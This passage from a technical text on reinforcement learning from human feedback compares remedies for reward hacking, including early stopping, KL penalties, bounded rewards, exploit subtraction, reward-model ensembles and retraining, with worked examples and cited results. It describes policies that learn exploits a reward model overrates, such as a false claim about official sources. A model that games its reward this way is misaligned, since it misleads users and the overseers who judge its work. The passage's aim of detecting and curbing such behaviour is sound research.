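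$$c_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} c_j$$

A correction therefore has to lower the exploit's reward by more than it lowers the others, because changing every reward in the group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. Several examples below use the earlier group, in which an exploit scores 3 and three ordinary responses score 1, so the exploit's advantage is 2.

### Stopping at an earlier checkpoint

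Early stopping applies fewer updates without changing the advantages. It works if the policy improved before the exploit spread. In the previous section's constructed run, the developers would return to step 200, where the win rate was 61%. The step-600 responses won only 58% even with the false sentence deleted, so the later steps added no measurable quality.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how much of its improvement a policy can lose when training continues past its best point. They used Dr. GRPO, whose advantages are proportional to RLOO's, to train Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. A larger gold reward model labelled the preference data and compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones. The starting policy won 15.7% of these comparisons. The Dr. GRPO policy won 55.8% at its best point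 but only 21.0% after 2,000 steps, losing 87% of the gain. Runs with groups of 4 and 16 samples per prompt ended with similar win rates to runs with groups of 8.

The 55.8% is an optimistic estimate of what early stopping achieves, because the best point was chosen using the gold reward model itself. A real run has only a noisy judge. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the one with the highest measured win rate will appear about 3.8 points better than it is. It is safer to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its quality on another.

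### Raising the KL penalty

With ℓ_i again standing for log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)), the penalty changes the advantage to

$$A_i = \Big(r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big) - \beta\Big(\ell_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j\Big)$$

Suppose the exploit is now 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, so ℓ is 6.9, and the probabilities of the ordinary responses haven't changed. The exploit's advantage falls from 2 to 1.31 if β is 0.1, and to −0.07 if β is 0.3, so the higher penalty stops the exploit from becoming more likely.

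But the penalty depends only on how much a response's probability has changed, not on whether the response is good. If a genuinely better response scores 2 and the others score 1, a β of 0.3 stops its growth once it is about 28 times as likely as before, while the exploit can become nearly 800 times as likely. Raising β therefore restricts modest improvements more than high-scoring exploits.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO runs, it worked like early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so they set β to zero in their other experiments.

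These findings may not carry over to RLOO, because PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. In an RLOO run with one step per batch, only the learning rate and any gradient clipping limit how far each update moves the policy.

The Dr. GRPO runs are closer to RLOO, and in them a moderate penalty helped but was not enough. With a β of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. Ono and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 0.2 and selected 0.01 for Pythia-1B, but this was the run that fell from 55.8% to 21.0%. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference policy but reduced exploration.

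### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that a KL penalty can fail completely if very large reward errors are not rare enough. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty$$

which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

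The proof constructs a policy that is almost identical to the reference policy but gives slightly more probability to responses with extreme scores. It raises the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score then rises by about c or more, while the divergence is at most roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

and shrinks towards zero as t grows.

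For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces scores above it 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. Its average score rises by about 15 points and its KL divergence is 0.15. With a threshold of one million, the average rises by the same 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112.

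If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't have a much higher average quality than the reference policy, so nearly all of the 15 points must be error. No value of β rules out such policies, because their divergence can be arbitrarily small. The same problem appears in the leave-one-out advantages. In a group with scores of 1,000, 1, 1 and 1, the first response has an advantage of 999. Even if the trained policy were already ten million times as likely as the reference policy to produce that response, the penalty with a β of 0.1 would subtract only 1.6.

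The theorem shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. RLOO would first have to sample one of the extreme responses, which occur once in a billion samples in the example. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They prove an opposite result for light-tailed errors. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. Independence is essential. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores leads to a true quality of about 1, not to unlimited quality. (Kwa and colleagues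 give the limit as 0, but the normal tail favours responses at the top of the interval.)

Two open reward models, based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, were tested for heavy tails. On 30,000 random token sequences, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while the results for Starling were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, which resemble real responses more closely, Starling's scores were also close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found a best score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

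This evidence suggests that the condition for total failure doesn't hold for these models, but it covers only two models and a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Since over-optimisation occurs anyway, Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that error and quality are dependent. Features that inflate the score also tend to make responses worse, and a KL penalty doesn't correct that.

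### Bounding the scores

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail failure. One way to bound it is to pass each score through the sigmoid function, centred on a reference score r₀ such as the average for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

$$\tilde r = \sigma(r - r_0)$$

The table shows the effect on two groups with r₀ = 1. In the first group, the response that scores 8 is an exploit. In the second, all four responses are good.

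| Group and centre | Scores | Advantages | Bounded scores | Advantages after bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With exploit, r₀ = 1 | 8, 3, 2, 1 | 6, −0.67, −2, −3.33 | 0.999, 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 0.295, 0.137, −0.062, −0.370 |
| All good, r₀ = 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | 0.9991, 0.9975, 0.9933, 0.9820 | 0.008, 0.006, 0.0004, −0.015 |
| All good, r₀ = 6.5 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | 0.818, 0.622, 0.378, 0.182 | 0.423, 0.163, −0.163, −0.423 |

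In the first group, the exploit's advantage shrinks by a factor of 20, while the difference between the responses that scored 3 and 1 shrinks by a factor of only 5. The response that scored 3 now gains probability instead of losing it. But the exploit still has the largest advantage, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores. Without a KL penalty, a long enough run would still converge on the exploit.

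With a KL penalty, the bound also limits how common the exploit can become. Two bounded scores differ by less than 1, so at the optimum, training can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 if β is 0.1. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would then end at about 2% or less. The same limit applies to excellent responses that are rare at the start.

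In the second group, bounding nearly erases the differences between good responses, reducing the variance of the scores by a factor of 28,000. If all training prompts looked like this, the minimum training time in the theorem by Razin and colleagues would be about 30 times as long. Moving the centre to 6.5 restores the differences, as the last row shows, but it also restores the reward for any exploit that scores a little above the new centre. The centre should come from separate samples, because a centre computed from the group itself would depend on the response being scored.

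Kwa and colleagues warn that the bound has to apply to each response's score. If one bounds only the average reward and errors are heavy-tailed, the best policies are again those with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. They also warn that bounding can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading program whose objective should account for huge losses.

### Removing the reward for an exploit

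If the diagnosis identifies a particular feature, one can correct for it directly. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that comes from exploitable features, and proposes several ways to train on them. In the group with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the exploit's score of 3 splits into a clean part of 1 and an exploitable part of 2. Training on the clean part alone gives four equal rewards and an advantage of zero, so training stops reinforcing the exploit but doesn't remove it. Subtracting the exploitable part from the clean part gives the exploit a reward of −1 and an advantage of −2, so the policy unlearns it. Another version adjusts the size of the subtraction during training to keep the exploitable part below a chosen ceiling.

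This kind of correction is only as good as its detector. If the developers of the constructed run subtract points for the exact sentence about official sources, the policy may learn a paraphrase that the reward model also overrates. Correcting for a broad feature such as length is also risky. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and similar methods, found that a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't reduce over-optimisation, and may have worsened it.

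Ono and colleagues instead reduce the influence of advantages whose sign might be wrong. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the features h_i from the reward model's last layer, whose weighted sum is the score. It computes how much those weights would have to change to reverse the sign of an advantage, and scales the advantage accordingly:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \tilde A_i = \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_i}\Big)A_i$$

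where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. If the exploit has an advantage of 2 and lies 4 units from the average, Δ is 0.5, and an ε of 0.4 reduces its advantage to 0.4. If Δ is below ε, the advantage changes sign. The method sets ε so that this happens to a chosen share of each batch, between 10 and 50% in the experiments. Since RLOO's advantages differ from Dr. GRPO's only by a constant factor, the weights would be the same in RLOO.

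The table gives final win rates on summaries and on AlpacaFarm's general instructions, as judged by a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The next part explains the ensemble, a competing remedy.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
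| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helped most where plain Dr. GRPO had failed. With a judge from an unrelated model family, all the Pythia-1B win rates were lower, but the methods ranked in the same order. The researchers chose every method's settings by the win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

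Most of the gain seems to come from down-weighting responses whose advantage is close to zero. On Pythia-1B, a simpler version that weighted responses only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3%. An exploit that scores far above the rest of its group could therefore keep most of its advantage under this method. Training with SignCert-PO also collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak.

### Combining several reward models

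An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, in the hope that a response that exploits one model will score low on the others. The combined reward can be the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The next table applies these rules to four responses, using half the variance of each response's three scores as the penalty. The last four columns contain leave-one-out advantages.

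| Response | Scores from models 1, 2, 3 | Model 1 alone | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | −2.33 | −1.33 | −0.83 | −0.58 |
| Exploit of model 1 | 5.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −1.37 | −2.24 |
| Exploit of all three | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.09 |

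Training on model 1's reward alone strongly reinforces the exploit specific to that model and makes the good answer less likely. Averaging the three models' rewards removes this exploit's advantage, and the two conservative rules make its advantage negative. But the exploit that all three models overrate gains a larger advantage under each successive rule, because model 1's exploit no longer raises the baseline for the shared exploit.

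The scores also have to be comparable before one combines them. Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants cancel in the leave-one-out baseline if one averages the models' scores, but not if one takes the minimum. A model whose scores on a prompt all happen to be 5 points lower than the others' would then determine every minimum. Subtracting each model's average score for the reference policy's responses to the prompt first avoids this. The models' scales should match too.

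*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules with simulated human preferences. Conservative rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially with noisy labels, while the mean helped less. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors, which policies exploited.

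A short calculation shows why. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the mean of M models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models reduces the error variance by a third, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than half in total. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the base model's responses, training on either gives similar results. It also gives a rate at which averaging improves the proxy. However, the base model's responses may rarely include the exploits that a policy later finds.

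In newer experiments by Ono and colleagues, an ensemble of three reward models with a disagreement penalty did worse than plain Dr. GRPO in all four summary settings and better in both instruction settings. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but three full-sized members did no better on Pythia-1B, at 5.9%. The members differed only in their random seeds, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found this kind of ensemble weaker.

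More varied models don't guarantee success either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems using the average verdict of four language models from different families. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

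### Collecting new preferences and retraining

New preference labels can train the reward model to score an exploit lower. If the exploit's score falls from 3 to 0 while ordinary responses still score 1, its advantage in the example group changes from 2 to −1. This addresses the cause, but it requires pairs in which only one response contains the exploit, because comparing two responses that both contain it gives little information about it. If 98% of the current policy's responses contain the exploit, fewer than 4% of random pairs meet this requirement. Pairing current responses with those from an earlier checkpoint gives many more useful comparisons.

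Gao and colleagues used their over-optimisation formula to predict the benefit of repeated retraining. If k rounds share a total distance d equally, and the constants a and b stay the same in each round, the final gold reward is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, one round ends at 0.79 and four rounds end at 6.33. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model allows the same gain as the first.

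*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. Each round used a gold reward model to label new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy on those labels, and then trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. Most settings used eight random seeds. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

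Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a divergence of about 200, but with retraining it stayed positive, even when the reward model used only the newest pairs. Pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round. Since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, pooling may have helped more here than it would in a project with plenty of data.

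Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. Such failures would be expected if most groups contain only the old exploit, since correcting its score then creates no advantage. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

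They also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With models of 70 million parameters, the mean was no better than the newest model alone. With models of 160 million, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. These were PPO runs with small models and a KL penalty of only 0.0001, so the figures won't transfer directly to RLOO.

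Ono and colleagues also tested retraining in a setting closer to RLOO's. They combined Dr. GRPO with a method that retrains the reward model during the run, using importance weights to keep it accurate on responses like the current policy's. Retraining every 100,000 samples raised the final win rate on Pythia-1B from 21.0% to 57.6%, close to SignCert-PO's 60.0%. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. The runs with retraining used a single seed, so the differences between 57.6%, 60.0% and 62.3% may be noise.

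Retraining the reward model can't remove an error that the labellers also make. If they believe the false claim about official sources, their new comparisons will keep its score high. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. Labellers therefore need a way to check the suspected exploit, and the judge that decides whether the repair worked should not have supplied the new labels.

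### Which remedy for which fault

| Diagnosed fault | Remedy | New failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rose, then fell | Return to the best earlier checkpoint | A noisy judge picks a lucky checkpoint, and the run forgoes later improvement |
| Quality falls as the policy drifts, with no single exploit identified | Raise β | Good responses that the reference policy seldom writes can't spread |
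| A few extreme scores dominate their groups | Bound the scores | Good responses become nearly tied and learning stalls |
| One known feature raises the score | Subtract its contribution | The policy finds a paraphrase, or good responses with the feature suffer |
| Many advantages may have the wrong sign | Scale down the fragile ones | Correct but small differences lose their effect or change sign |
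| Reward models disagree about the top-scored responses | Use a conservative ensemble | Exploits that all members share gain a larger advantage |
| The reward model misjudges current samples | Collect new preferences, retrain and restart from an earlier policy | The labellers' own biases become the next exploit |
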